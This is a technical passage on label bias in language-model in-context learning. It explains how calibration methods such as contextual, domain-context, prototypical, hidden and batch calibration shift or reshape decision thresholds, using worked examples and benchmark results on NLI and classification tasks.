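The label bias b changes whenever the examples change. Some systems look up new examples for each question, such as those that share the most words with it, so every question has its own b. Measuring b by running the model on extra inputs would multiply the computation needed for each answer. In *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning*, Tan, Hou and colleagues (2025) tried to predict b from information that the model already produces while it reads the prompt.

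Their account treats the model as if it were doing Bayesian inference one example at a time. The model holds a set of hypotheses z about the task, such as how labels are assigned, and a degree of belief in each. Its class prior, meaning how probable it finds each label before seeing the question, is the average over those hypotheses. After an example with input e and label y, the prior for any label y′ becomes

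new p(y′) = old p(y′) + Cov[ p(y′ | z), p(e, y | z) ] / E[ p(e, y | z) ]

where the covariance and the average E run over the hypotheses, weighted by current belief. The covariance gives the direction. It is usually positive for the label that the example had and negative for the others. The divisor is how likely the model found the whole example, so an unlikely example moves the prior further.

Suppose there are only two hypotheses, that 80% of the answers are "True" or that 20% are, and the model assigns the first a probability of 0.9. Its prior for "True" is then 0.74. The covariance has the same size, 0.0324, whichever label comes next. An expected "True" raises the prior by 0.0324/0.74, or about 4 percentage points, while an unexpected "False" lowers it by 0.0324/0.26, or about 12 percentage points.

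Tan and colleagues define the surprise of an example as minus the log of the probability that the model gave to its label just before reading it:

surprise = −log p(y | e, earlier examples)

A label that the model gave a probability of 0.9 has a surprise of 0.11, and one that it gave 0.1 has a surprise of 2.30. The model processes the examples in order, so one pass over the prompt gives the surprise of every example. The link to the formula is not exact, because the formula divides by the probability of the whole example and surprise covers only its label. Tan and colleagues say that the relationship is not guaranteed, and they test it.

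They used four binary classification tasks: spotting AI-written scientific abstracts, judging whether two sentences are paraphrases, judging whether a sentence answers a question, and judging whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. For each task, they inserted one new example into a fixed prompt, recorded how surprising the example was, and measured the class prior afterwards. They repeated this with many examples. On all four tasks, the more surprising an example was, the further it moved the prior toward its own class, and the correlations were statistically significant.

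The pattern was clear only within each label. When Tan and colleagues pooled positive and negative examples, the correlation was sometimes unstable because the prior also shifted away from the label just inserted, which they call anti-recency bias. Their account doesn't explain this shift, since a Bayesian learner should find a label more likely after seeing it. The brake heads in Qwen3-4B are a plausible cause. They push against the last label most strongly in short prompts, and the anti-recency bias in Tan and colleagues' tests also faded as the number of examples rose from 3 to 20.

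Surprise Calibration corrects for these shifts by learning how they build up over a prompt. For each example, it records one number per label. The example's own label gets its surprise, a positive number, and every other label gets the log of its probability, a negative number. A small recurrent neural network takes these numbers in order and outputs an adjustment for each label, which the method adds to that label's log-probability for the question. The network is trained on labelled questions, and the language model does not change. Because the adjustment depends only on the examples, it is still the same shift for every question that follows them.

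With three examples chosen by word overlap, average accuracy over eight datasets rose by 4.59 points for Qwen2.5-3B and 3.54 points for Qwen2.5-7B compared with plain prompting. Three of the datasets are NLI tasks, namely the three-way MNLI, the smaller two-way RTE, and QNLI, which asks whether a sentence answers a question:

| Dataset | 3B, plain | 3B, corrected | 7B, plain | 7B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
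| MNLI | 66.8% | 76.3% | 67.0% | 81.2% |
| RTE | 75.8% | 84.5% | 83.4% | 83.8% |
| QNLI | 72.7% | 78.0% | 80.3% | 80.5% |
| Film reviews | 89.7% | 89.7% | 94.5% | 95.0% |
| Average of all eight | 74.1% | 78.7% | 77.4% | 81.0% |

The gains are uneven, with MNLI alone accounting for half of the larger model's average gain. Tan and colleagues write that the method never did worse than plain prompting in these tests. However, the smaller model lost about 2 points on film reviews when the prompt had one or two examples.

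Surprise also probably isn't what makes the correction work. In one test, the network received only the sign of each input number, with its size set to 1, so the input still indicated which labels had appeared and in what order, but not how unexpected they were. For the smaller model, this lowered accuracy by less than a point on film reviews, paraphrases and question answering, and raised it slightly on MNLI, from 76.3% to 77.0%. Most of the benefit on those datasets seems to come from learning how a given sequence of labels biases the model.

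### When many examples override what a label means

Predictions also depend on what the label words meant in pretraining. Researchers test the relative influence of these meanings and the examples by flipping the labels, for instance by marking every positive review as negative, and checking whether the model follows the reversed rule. To follow it, the model has to reverse the sign of r(x), the part of its score that tracks the right answer, which changing b cannot do.

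Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested flipped labels with up to eight examples on eight models of 1 to 12 billion parameters, and concluded that small models cannot learn flipped label meanings from examples. LLaMA-3.1-8B classified 90.4% of film-review sentences correctly with no examples. After eight flipped examples, it followed the ordinary meaning 47.4% of the time and the flipped meaning 52.6%, both close to chance. On MNLI, where the examples rotated the three labels, it gave the rotated label only 27.0% of the time.

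Eight examples may simply be too few. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, went up to 128, and found that models change their behaviour suddenly after a long flat stretch. They fitted the log-odds of following the rule in the examples, after N of them, with

c + g·N^(1−α)

Here c is the model's initial preference, which is negative if pretraining favours a different rule from the one in the examples. The weight of the evidence is g, and α, between 0 and 1, makes each further example count for less. The model switches to the rule in the examples when the sum crosses zero. With g = 1 and α = 0.5, doubling c from −4 to −8 quadruples the number of examples needed to switch, from 16 to 64.

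One of their tests used financial news sentences with the labels positive, neutral and negative swapped. The formula, with an added term for a separate intervention on the model's activations, predicted held-out behaviour with a correlation of 0.96. The swapped labels took substantially more examples to learn than the yes-or-no questions in the main experiments. On those questions, a model with 70 billion parameters switched after only a few examples. Krishna Kumar's coin-toss result at eight examples is what this curve would produce near the switching point. His accuracy was also still falling as he added examples, which a fixed limit would not explain.

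Larger models learn flipped labels more easily. Gao and Gao found that, with at most twelve examples, the log-odds in favour of the flipped label rose steadily in the Qwen3 family, from −0.03 at 0.6 billion parameters to 1.05 (odds of nearly three to one) at 8 billion. The task also matters. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that every model it tested, including some with little more than a billion parameters, learned flipped labels on tasks such as hate-speech detection. But *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reports that prompting alone did very badly, and fine-tuning much better, on a flipped version of a task that asks whether a series of steps leads back to its starting point.

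There is less evidence on prompts with several hundred examples. Liu cites a 2024 paper on many-shot prompting by Agarwal and colleagues as showing that many examples can overcome a bias, while Krishna Kumar cites it as showing that smaller models struggle to flip labels even with hundreds of examples. Both can be true if the outcome depends on model size.

More examples can also make predictions more biased. Guo and Yuan describe models that give the same answer to every question, even though the labels in the prompt are perfectly balanced. *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) studied models given examples in which one label always went with longer texts. The models began to use length as a cue at around eight examples, and usually relied on it more as examples were added.

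### Choosing label proportions by hand

Because the mix of labels in the prompt shifts b, an experimenter can change the mix to correct a biased model. The Megatron-Turing team did this with two "True" examples, which raised accuracy on HANS by about 3 points. If a new mix adds d to the log-odds s(x) of every input, the model answers "True" whenever s(x) + d is above zero. Keeping the original prompt and moving the threshold from zero to −d would give the same answers.

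Changing the mix of labels in the examples is a poor way to correct a bias. The mix can change only in steps, and with two classes, four examples allow five proportions. The effect of each step on the predictions is hard to foresee, and with anti-recency the predictions can even shift the wrong way. Changing the mix also means changing the example sentences, which can alter r(x) and h(x) along with b. Liu and Wang drew four film-review examples at random ten times, keeping the proportions, order and format fixed, and accuracy still varied widely.

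Tuning the mix of labels also takes a lot of compute, because the model has to run again for every prompt. Four examples with two labels can come in 16 different label sequences, and eight examples in 256. Trying all 16 with five random draws of examples each, on 300 labelled questions, takes 24,000 runs of the model. Tuning a threshold takes only 300, because the experimenter can save the scores and test any number of cut-offs without running the model again.

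The best example found in such a search will also look better than it is. Ahmad and colleagues tried five random draws of a single example, gave each to both the answering model and the grading model, and measured the accuracy of the whole system. Accuracy ranged from 53.1% to 71.2%. The best draw gained 16.1 points over the baseline, nearly three times the average gain of 5.9 points, which was too small to distinguish from chance with so few draws.

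## What shifting a class mean does to the decisions

Subtracting a number from a model's scores shifts them by exactly that number and needs no new prompt, whereas changing the examples in a prompt shifts them by an unpredictable amount. Subtraction is simple enough that one can work out beforehand which mistakes it can correct.

### From a prior to a threshold

Let x now stand for the sentence pair alone, and C for the context, meaning everything in the prompt that stays the same from pair to pair, such as the wording and the solved examples. Without a correction, the answer is the label y with the largest p(y|x, C). The model also has an unconditional label probability, p(y|C), which is how likely it finds each label under this prompt before it reads the pair. The correction picks the label whose probability rose most, in proportion, when the model read the pair:

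choose the y with the largest log p(y|x, C) − log p(y|C)

Suppose the model's unconditional probabilities are 0.60 for "True" and 0.20 for "False", and that after reading some pair it gives them 0.30 and 0.20. Reading the pair halved the probability of "True" and left that of "False" unchanged, so the corrected answer is "False".

With two labels, "True" wins when its difference is the larger of the two. Collecting the unconditional terms on one side gives

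s(x) > t, where t = log [ p("True"|C) / p("False"|C) ]

The correction changes only the threshold on the label log-odds, from zero to a single number, t. In the example, t is log 3, about 1.10, and s(x) is 0.41, so the pair falls below the threshold.

*Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning* (Gundem, Dong and colleagues, 2025) shows that every method that divides by an estimate of p(y|C) works this way, however it makes the estimate. With n labels, such a method adds to each of the n − 1 log-odds between a label and a reference label its own constant, so three-way NLI has two constants to set.

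### What a shift cannot reorder

A threshold t determines how many pairs get the answer "True" but does not affect their ranking. If one pair scores 2 above another, subtracting t from both leaves the gap at 2. Any measure that depends only on the ranking therefore stays the same.

The usual measure of ranking, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC, comes from radar and medicine. Hassanzad and Hajian-Tilaki (2024), in *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers*, imagine a test on which patients average 80 and healthy people 60. Lowering the cut-off from 70 to 65 catches more patients but wrongly flags more healthy people. The ROC curve plots this trade-off for every possible cut-off, with the share of patients caught on the vertical axis and the share of healthy people wrongly flagged on the horizontal axis. The AUC equals the probability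 that a randomly chosen patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy person. It is 1 when the two groups do not overlap and 0.5 when the test does no better than chance. Transforming the scores does not change the AUC if their order stays the same.

In NLI, the entailed pairs take the place of the patients and s(x) the place of the test result. Here are eight invented pairs from a model that leans toward "False", and leans further on word-overlap pairs than on subsequence pairs:

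| Type of pair | s(x), entailed | s(x), not entailed |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | −1.0, −2.2 | −3.5, −4.0 |
| Subsequence | −0.2, −0.5 | −1.5, −3.0 |

All eight scores are below zero, so without a correction the model answers "False" every time. Four rules for placing the threshold give these results:

| Rule | Threshold | Right answers | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0 | 4 of 8 | 15/16 |
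| Overall mean | −1.99 | 6 of 8 | 15/16 |
| Best single threshold | for example −2.5 | 7 of 8 | 15/16 |
| Separate mean for each type | −2.68 and −1.30 | 8 of 8 | 16/16 |

There are 16 ways to match an entailed pair with a non-entailed one, and the entailed pair scores higher in 15 of them. The exception is an entailed word-overlap pair at −2.2, which scores below a non-entailed subsequence pair at −1.5. Any single threshold therefore gets at least one of these two pairs wrong. Subtracting the overall mean makes the model answer "True" to exactly half the pairs, but two of the eight answers are still wrong.

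Separate means remove the last error because they move the two types by different amounts, which changes the order of pairs across types. Unlike a single shift, they require someone to know which type each pair belongs to, and each type must contain about as many entailments as non-entailments. I built both conditions into the example, but a user with a stream of ordinary sentence pairs has neither.

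A "class mean" can be an average of log-probabilities or of probabilities. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan et al., 2023) describes dividing by the prior and subtracting each label's mean from its log-probability as the same step, but the log of an average differs from the average of the logs. Averaging the eight log-odds gives a threshold of −1.99. Averaging the corresponding probabilities gives 0.184, which converts back to a threshold of −1.49 and makes 7 of the 8 answers right. The extra correct answer is the pair at −1.5, which is only about 0.01 below the new threshold. With only a few inputs, the choice of average can change several answers.

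The AUC indicates whether a shift is worth trying. A model with a high AUC and poor accuracy has useful scores but a badly placed threshold. This was true of GPT-3 on the film-review prompt, where moving the threshold gave 94% accuracy. If the AUC is near 0.5, a shift can balance the answers without improving them. Guo and Yuan studied 45 cases in which a model gave nearly every input the same label. One offset per case restored the balance of answers in all 45 but restored accuracy in only 36, because the scores in the other nine held no information about the question.

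### The assumption that the labels are balanced

Gundem and colleagues use Bayes' rule to write out what a complete correction would need. For two labels, with P* for the true frequencies, it is

log [ P*("True"|x) / P*("False"|x) ] = s(x) − t + log [ P*("True") / P*("False") ] + d(x)

The term d(x) depends on the input and covers any difference between the true distributions of entailed and non-entailed pairs and the model's distributions for them. The third term is the log of the true odds of entailment, which is zero only when half of all pairs are entailments. A plain shift keeps only s(x) − t, so it assumes balanced labels.

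When that assumption fails, the shift can lower the accuracy of a model that needed no correction. Suppose that, out of ten pairs, three non-entailments score −0.5, six non-entailments score −2.0, and one entailment scores +1.0. With the threshold at zero, all ten answers are right. The mean score is −1.25. Subtracting it raises the three pairs at −0.5 to +0.75, so the model answers "True" to them and accuracy falls to 70%, while the AUC stays at 1.

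The mean fell to −1.25 because most of the pairs were non-entailments. Since s(x) = r(x) + b + h(x), the mean score over a set of inputs is b plus the averages of r(x) and h(x). If entailments and non-entailments are equally common and score equally far from the middle, r(x) averages zero. Otherwise the mean depends on both the model's bias and the make-up of the set. A model that answers "False" nine times out of ten may be biased or may be right, and the scores alone are not always enough to tell which.

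The size of the error has a simple formula. Let c₁ be the average score of the truly entailed pairs, c₀ that of the others, and π the share of entailments. The mean then differs from the midpoint between the two groups by

(π − ½)(c₁ − c₀)

In the ten-pair example, c₁ is 1.0, c₀ is −1.5 and π is 0.1, so the mean lies 1.0 below the midpoint of −0.25. A threshold at the midpoint would classify all ten pairs correctly. The formula also shows that the damage is greater for a better model, because a better model puts the two groups further apart.

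A user who knows the true proportions can add the missing term back. For one entailment in ten, the term is log(1/9), or about −2.20, and adding it moves the threshold from −1.25 to +0.95. All ten answers are then right again, though the entailed pair clears the threshold by only 0.05. Imbalance affects the threshold much more than the ranking. *Area under the ROC Curve has the most consistent evaluation* reports that the AUC stayed mostly flat as the share of positive cases changed, with small fluctuations when positives were very rare.

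With some labelled data, a user can instead tune how much of the mean to subtract. Zhou and colleagues multiply the mean by a strength γ, where 0 means no correction and 1 means full correction, and keep the value that gives the best accuracy on the labelled data. Across their 13 tasks, this improved accuracy by about one point on average over the full correction. The best strengths do not overlap in the two invented examples. The eight-pair set gets the most answers right, 7, when γ is between about 0.5 and 0.75 or between 1.1 and 1.5, while the ten-pair set gets all ten right only when γ is at most 0.4. A strength that suits one mix of labels may therefore be wrong for another.

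### Sliding, turning and bending the boundary

Zhou and colleagues compare the methods by drawing the boundary between the two answers on a graph with one label's score on each axis. Without a correction, the boundary is the diagonal on which the scores are equal. Subtracting a mean from each score shifts this line without changing its slope. Dividing each probability by its prior rotates the line about the origin. For example, with priors of 0.60 for "True" and 0.20 for "False", the boundary becomes the line on which "True" is three times as probable as "False".

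Whether a correction turns the decision line or slides it depends on the axes. On log-probability axes, "three times as probable" becomes "larger by 1.10", so a correction that turns the line on probability axes slides it instead. Dividing probabilities therefore gives the same decisions as subtracting logs. Subtracting a mean from the raw probabilities can give different ones, because the model also gives some probability to words that are not labels. For example, a pair with 0.30 for "True" and 0.20 for "False" has a larger difference than a pair with 0.03 and 0.01 (0.10 against 0.02) but smaller log-odds (0.41 against 1.10). Rescaling the two probabilities to sum to one before subtracting avoids this reordering.

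Gundem and colleagues learned a slope as well as a shift, so the corrected log-odds are w·s(x) + b. With two labels, a positive slope gives the same decisions as a shift alone, since w·s(x) + b is above zero exactly when s(x) is above −b/w. A negative slope reverses the ranking of the inputs, which no shift can do. In their illustration, where the model's scores tend to favor the wrong label, the best shift raises accuracy from 30% to 50%, and a negative slope raises it to 80%. With more than two labels, slopes that differ between labels can change the answers even when all of them are positive.

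They fitted the slopes and constants on the prompt's own examples, using some as the prompt and the rest as questions with known answers. Across three models of about 7 billion parameters and nine datasets, none of them NLI, this beat the best shift by an average of 7.1 points in macro-F1, which gives every label equal weight. A version with every slope fixed at 1 also beat the other shifts, so part of the gain came from a better-sized shift.

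The most striking result is on film reviews with five grades from very negative to very positive, where Qwen2-7B scored 24% with eight examples, 25% with the other methods and 44% with the learned slopes. For "negative" against "very negative", the average learned slope was −0.19 and the constant −1.29, so the corrected score favours "negative" only when the original log-odds are below about −6.8. For most inputs, then, the fitted rule probably ignores the model's preference between the two labels and picks "very negative", rather than reversing that preference as the negative slope suggests.

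Han, Hao and colleagues (2022), in *Prototypical Calibration for Few-shot Learning of Language Models*, let the boundary bend. Their method looks for clusters in the model's outputs and needs no labels:

1. Run the model on a set of unlabelled inputs and record the log-probability of each label for each input.
2. Fit a Gaussian mixture, which describes the points as a blend of bell-shaped clouds, one per label, each with its own centre and spread. The fit starts from 100 random guesses.
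3. Match clouds to labels so that the clouds' average log-probabilities for their own labels add up to the largest possible total, and keep the fit with the highest total.
4. Give a new input the label of the cloud under which its scores are most likely.

The boundary between two clouds of different spread is curved. The mixture also estimates the share of inputs in each cloud, but Han and colleagues discard these shares because label proportions may differ between the unlabelled set and the test set. This reduces the balanced-label problem. A balanced set still gave the best accuracy, but on both datasets Han and colleagues tried, even a very unbalanced set did better than Zhao and colleagues' contextual calibration.

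However, clusters in the scores may not match the true classes. The simplest clustering method, which Han and colleagues use to start the fit, would split the ten pairs above into the six at −2.0 and the other four, making the same three errors as the overall mean. Matching clusters to labels by their average scores also works only if the model's scores tend in the right direction, so the method cannot correct a reversed ranking.

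Prototypical Calibration scored on average 13 points higher than plain prompting and 6 points higher than contextual calibration across nine text classification datasets and five models of 0.8 to 176 billion parameters. The gain was smaller for the largest model. It did not help GPT-2-XL on RTE, the only NLI task among the nine. Han and colleagues explain that the task was too hard for a model of that size. Its outputs no longer distinguished the classes, so a better decision boundary could not help.

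Zhou and colleagues found the method erratic on tasks that involve more than one text. With one example per class in the prompt and Google's PaLM 2-L model, it raised accuracy on RTE from 75.1% to 86.6%. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, it lowered accuracy from 90.0% to 64.4%, with a standard deviation of 22 points across five prompts. They also found that its accuracy settled only with more than 500 unlabelled inputs. Han and colleagues had found small sets sufficient, but mostly on easier tasks such as film reviews. A straight boundary is less prone to error because it has fewer quantities to estimate.

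### Class centroids in the hidden state

All these methods start from the label probabilities. The model computes them from its last hidden state, a list of a few thousand numbers, h, that summarises the prompt at the point where the answer comes next. Each word in the vocabulary has its own vector E, and the word's raw score is the product E·h. The label log-odds are therefore

s(x) = (E_True − E_False) · h

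which is the position of h along one fixed direction. A shift moves the cut-off along that direction and cannot turn it. If the model separates entailed from non-entailed pairs along some other direction, the label words miss most of the difference.

Suppose, as a toy example, that each hidden state has two numbers and the label-word scores depend only on the first. The entailed pairs are at (0.5, 2) and (−0.5, 2), and the others are at (0.5, −2) and (−0.5, −2). No threshold on the first number classifies more than two of the four pairs correctly, although the second number separates the classes perfectly.

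Cho, Sakai and colleagues (2024), in *Token-based Decision Criteria Are Suboptimal in In-context Learning*, argue that real models have this problem. The vectors of hand-picked words such as "positive" and "negative" need not point along the direction in which the classes differ. When they plotted a 2.7-billion-parameter model's hidden states on restaurant reviews, the two classes were much better separated along the line between their centres than along the label-word direction, where they overlapped heavily.

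Their remedy, Hidden Calibration, ignores the label probabilities. It runs the model on prompts whose right answers are known, averages the last hidden states for each true label, and calls each average a class centroid. A new input gets the label of the nearest centroid. With two labels and centroids c_True and c_False, comparing the distances comes down to

(c_True − c_False) · h > ½ ( |c_True|² − |c_False|² )

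This is again a threshold on one direction, but the direction now comes from labelled data instead of from two words.

A class mean averages one label's score over all inputs, whatever their true labels, whereas a class centroid averages the positions of only the inputs that belong to the class. In the ten-pair example, applying the nearest-centroid rule to the scores puts the threshold at −0.25, the midpoint between the two centroids, and classifies every pair correctly, compared with 70% when the threshold is the overall mean. In the eight-pair example, the labels are balanced, so the midpoint and the overall mean are both −1.99.

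Cho and colleagues tested the method on 6 models with 1.6 to 34 billion parameters and 10 text classification datasets, using 16 labelled examples per class. It beat the strongest of six baselines by about 20%. They report gains of up to about 100% over plain prompting, so these figures are probably relative improvements in macro-F1 rather than percentage points. On the one model where they varied the amount of data, the method outperformed the baselines with only one labelled example per class. On a film-review task, its accuracy changed little when they altered the template, the label proportions or the order of the examples.

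They then measured how much the two classes' score distributions overlap, since half the overlapping area is the lowest error rate any threshold could reach on balanced classes. The overlap stayed high for every method based on label words, however many examples the prompt had. Along the centroid direction it was much smaller, and it shrank as they added examples. This supports their argument better than the accuracy figures do, because the accuracy comparison is not quite even. All methods received the same labelled examples, but a shift based on class means does not use the labels, and Gundem and colleagues found that even a pure shift improves when labels determine its size.

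Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*, extended the argument to NLI, which made up three of their six datasets. They proved that accuracy can't exceed that of the best linear boundary through the hidden states. Label words reach this limit when the difference between their vectors points along the best direction for separating the classes and no other word outscores them. In Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, the classes were almost as separable with no examples in the prompt as with eight, yet accuracy differed by about 80 points. The examples mostly turned the hidden states toward the label words. *Context-Gated Associative Retrieval* (2026) likewise found that the classes separated in the early and middle layers and lined up with the label words only in the last ones. It used three classification datasets, two of which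 Yang and colleagues had also used.

However, the 80-point gap overstates the damage to the label log-odds, because Yang and colleagues count any answer outside the label words as an error. When they disabled the attention heads that copy labels from the examples, accuracy fell from 80.6% to 2.5%. Guessing between the labels would score far higher, so the model must mostly have been producing other words. Comparing only the probabilities of the two label words would avoid those errors without any correction.

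Hidden Calibration needs labelled examples for every class, whereas shifting a class mean needs none. It also needs the model's hidden states, which people who run an open-weight model can read but which commercial services generally do not return. Someone who can see only the probabilities of the label words can only move or reshape the boundary between the classes.

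## Ways to estimate the unconditional label probabilities

The correction divides each label's probability by p(y|C), the probability the model gives that label before it is given the sentence pair. A model only continues a text, so to estimate p(y|C) the experimenter has to put something in place of the pair, and the methods differ mainly in what they substitute. The Megatron-Turing team did not say which method it used.

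### A short task string

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) considers multiple-choice questions whose answers are free text. In one, about what a person should use to submerge himself in water, the best option is "whirlpool bath". GPT-3 gives more probability to "bathtub", which is not an option, and this leaves less for "whirlpool bath". A rare phrase can therefore score lower than a worse answer that is more common.

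Their remedy scores an answer by how much the question raised its probability:

score(y) = P(y | question) / P(y | domain string)

The domain string is a short part of the prompt, usually its ending, that stays the same from question to question. For "The bar closed because", it is "because". The method uses this string because the models' estimates of P(y) with no context varied widely. It is called domain-conditional PMI because the log of the ratio is known in information theory as pointwise mutual information (PMI). For NLI with two fixed labels, the string might be "True or False? Answer:", and one extra run of the model would be enough for the whole test.

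The method was best or tied for best on 63% to 87% of 16 zero-shot tests, depending on the size of the model. The NLI results are weaker. On RTE, the method raised the largest GPT-3's score from 56.0% to 64.3% but lowered the 6.7-billion-parameter version's from 55.2% to 48.7%. Always choosing the more common label scores 52.7%.

The string in a zero-shot test contains no solved examples, so it captures the model's bias toward certain words but not the effect of examples. Guo and Yuan compared the label word each model favored when the prompt was only the answer slot with the label it gave to nearly every input once the prompt included examples. The two matched in 28 of 37 cases. In the other nine, subtracting the bias measured without examples would have pushed the scores the wrong way. One of the models, iLLaDA, favored "safe" when given a question without examples but answered "unsafe"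 every time when given examples. Keeping the examples in the string avoids the problem and makes the method almost the same as the next one.

### A content-free input

Zhao and colleagues replaced the test input with a placeholder such as "N/A" and kept the rest of the prompt, including the examples. The placeholder gives no reason to prefer either label, so they treated any remaining preference as bias. With two film reviews as examples and "N/A" as the third, GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%. Dividing each label's probability for a real input by its probability for "N/A" moves the cut-off for "Positive" from 50% to 61.8%, or 0.48 in log-odds. They called this contextual calibration because the probabilities for "N/A" change with the examples.

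In their experiments, they averaged the probabilities from three placeholders, "N/A", an empty string, and the marker that BERT-type models use for a blank. This takes three extra runs per prompt, so a test of 1,000 questions takes 1,003 runs, and any change to the prompt means estimating the probabilities again. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, an August 2026 study of tasks with ordered labels, listed the labels in natural and reversed order, so it needed a separate "N/A" run for each order. It also set a minimum of 10⁻¹⁰ for the estimated probabilities, because dividing by a number close to zero would favor whichever label the model had almost ruled out.

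Accuracy depends substantially on the choice of placeholder. With one film review in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 66.5% uncorrected. Every placeholder that Zhao and colleagues tried improved on that, but accuracy was 69.1% with "the", 74.2% with "N/A" and about 79% with "the man.", with a string of random letters, or with the average of the three standard placeholders. On news topics, "abc" was the worst choice, at 57.3% against 66.5% for the average of three. An experimenter without labelled data can't tell which placeholders are good, which is a reason to average several.

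Contextual calibration helped a great deal with sorting texts by topic. On DBPedia, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 went from 22.0% to 59.7% with no examples. On RTE the same model hardly moved:

| Examples in the prompt | RTE, plain | RTE, corrected | CB, plain | CB, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.8% | 57.8% | 30.4% | 48.2% |
| 1 | 62.9% | 62.8% | 50.9% | 51.8% |
| 4 | 58.7% | 60.4% | 45.2% | 60.7% |
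| 8 | 66.2% | 65.5% | 59.6% | 65.0% |

CommitmentBank (CB) is a small three-way NLI test. The uncorrected scores on it vary a lot, which suggests that label bias caused much of the error, and a shift can remove that bias.

### Random words from the task's own texts

Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for in-context Learning*, found a label preference that the input "N/A" does not reveal. They gave GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, random words from a collection of tweets used to test hate-speech detection. The model assigned 95% probability to "hate" and 5% to "neutral", but showed no such preference when given random English words. They use the term domain-label bias for this effect, in which the vocabulary of the tweets alone is enough to bias the model.

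In the sum s(x) = r(x) + b + h(x), the effect of the tweets' vocabulary belongs to h(x), because it depends on the input. But if nearly every tweet in the collection uses such words, the effect is about the same each time, and a single shift can remove the shared part.

Domain-context calibration measures that shared part:

1. Pool the words of the task's texts, with no labels. About 50 texts are enough.
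2. Draw words at random until the jumble is as long as an average text.
3. Put it in the prompt in place of the test input, and record the probability of each label.
4. Repeat 20 times and average the probabilities.
5. Divide by the averages when classifying real inputs.

A longer jumble of words gives a better estimate of how the prompt affects an input of normal length. When Fei and colleagues tested the longest and shortest texts separately, they needed long jumbles for long texts and short ones for short texts. They also found that replacing "N/A" with a single random English word helped GPT-J, because "N/A" itself biases the model toward some labels. On film and product reviews, correcting with "N/A" left the model biased toward "positive", and a longer string of "N/A"s increased that bias.

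On 24 datasets with eight examples in the prompt, GPT-J's macro-F1 averages about 49 without a correction, 50 with contextual calibration and 59 with domain-context calibration. The 20% gain that Fei and colleagues report is relative, equal to about ten points. About half of the gain comes from the ten detection tasks, such as detecting hate speech. The four NLI datasets had the least domain-label bias, presumably because premises and hypotheses cover ordinary subjects in ordinary words. With GPT-3 on RTE, plain prompting scored 61.8, calibrating with random words scored 64.5 and calibrating with "N/A" scored 65.8. On CB, neither correction beat plain prompting. Random words helped GPT-J more on RTE, raising its score from 43.1 to 50.3, but guessing would also score about 50.

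Another way to avoid domain-label bias is to choose labels unrelated to the subject. When Fei and colleagues renamed the hate-speech labels "X" and "Y", the bias disappeared, but the model also lost some of its ability to do the task. Keeping the meaningful labels and applying the correction worked best.

### Why placeholders mislead on sentence pairs

Both methods assume that the stand-in gives the model nothing to judge, but this assumption can fail when the prompt has two slots to fill. Zhou and colleagues filled both slots with "N/A" in QNLI, a task where the model decides whether a sentence answers a question, and the model leaned toward "entailment". They suggest that because the two texts are identical, and a text entails itself, the model treats the empty prompt as a real pair whose correct label is "entailment".

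Estimating label bias by using "N/A" as both premise and hypothesis can set the decision threshold too high. Suppose a model would score entailed pairs at +2 and other pairs at −2, but a label bias of +0.5 shifts these scores to +2.5 and −1.5. The right threshold is 0.5. If the model scores the "N/A" pair like an entailed pair, the estimated bias is 2.5, and so is the threshold. Because entailed pairs also score 2.5, a small amount of noise is then enough to misclassify half of them. If the model also gives higher scores to pairs with more word overlap, the threshold rises further, because the two placeholders are identical. This additional error would do less harm on HANS, where every pair also has full word overlap, so the subtraction would remove an effect that all the pairs share.

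This account is plausible, but Zhou and colleagues offer it as a hypothesis, and part of their paper seems to conflict with it. Subtracting too much from "entailment" should make the corrected answers lean toward "not entailment", but the caption to their plot of corrected QNLI scores describes a bias toward entailment.

With PaLM 2-S, a smaller version of Google's 2023 language model, contextual calibration lowered accuracy on QNLI from 81.2% to 56.9%, and calibrating with random words lowered it to 65.6%. Zhou and colleagues suspect that random words hurt accuracy because the model finds accidental relations between the two random texts, or between those texts and the solved examples.

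### The average over real questions

Batch Calibration, the method that Zhou and colleagues proposed instead, has no stand-in. It runs the model on the actual test questions, averages each label's score over them, and subtracts the average:

corrected score of y = log p(y|x, C) − average over the batch of log p(y|x′, C)

One way to estimate the unconditional label probabilities is to average the model's label probabilities over the test questions. This needs no true labels, and it needs no extra runs because the model has to answer those questions anyway. If questions arrive in a stream, the method keeps a running average. The tenth batch, for example, counts for one tenth of the estimate, so the estimate is steadier for later answers than for early ones. The same question can therefore get a different answer depending on what else was in the batch.

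Zhou and colleagues found that about ten unlabelled questions were enough for strong results. Whether ten is enough probably depends on how far the model's scores are from the middle. If half of all pairs in an entailment task are entailments, a random ten will contain at least seven of one label about a third of the time. In a model that scores +2 and −2, a seven-to-three split moves the average by 0.8. That shift does no harm if the pairs score near +2 and −2, but it changes many answers if most score near the middle, as they do when the task is hard for the model.

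They compared five methods on 13 tasks, seven of them NLI, with one example per class in the prompt and five different draws of the examples:

| Method | Average, PaLM 2-S | Average, PaLM 2-L | QNLI, PaLM 2-S | QNLI, PaLM 2-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 66.2% | 75.2% | 81.2% | 64.7% |
| Contextual calibration | 62.4% | 77.8% | 56.9% | 69.7% |
| Domain-context calibration | 65.0% | 76.9% | 65.6% | 69.0% |
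| Prototypical calibration | 67.7% | 76.1% | 69.8% | 61.0% |
| Batch Calibration | 74.4% | 81.1% | 82.5% | 87.9% |

Batch Calibration has the best average with both models. Contextual calibration made the smaller model worse and the larger one better, and it improved PaLM 2-L by five points on QNLI. So whether "N/A" gives a misleading estimate of the label probabilities depends on the model as well as the task. Batch Calibration's 23-point gain on QNLI with PaLM 2-L shows how much a badly placed threshold can lower accuracy.

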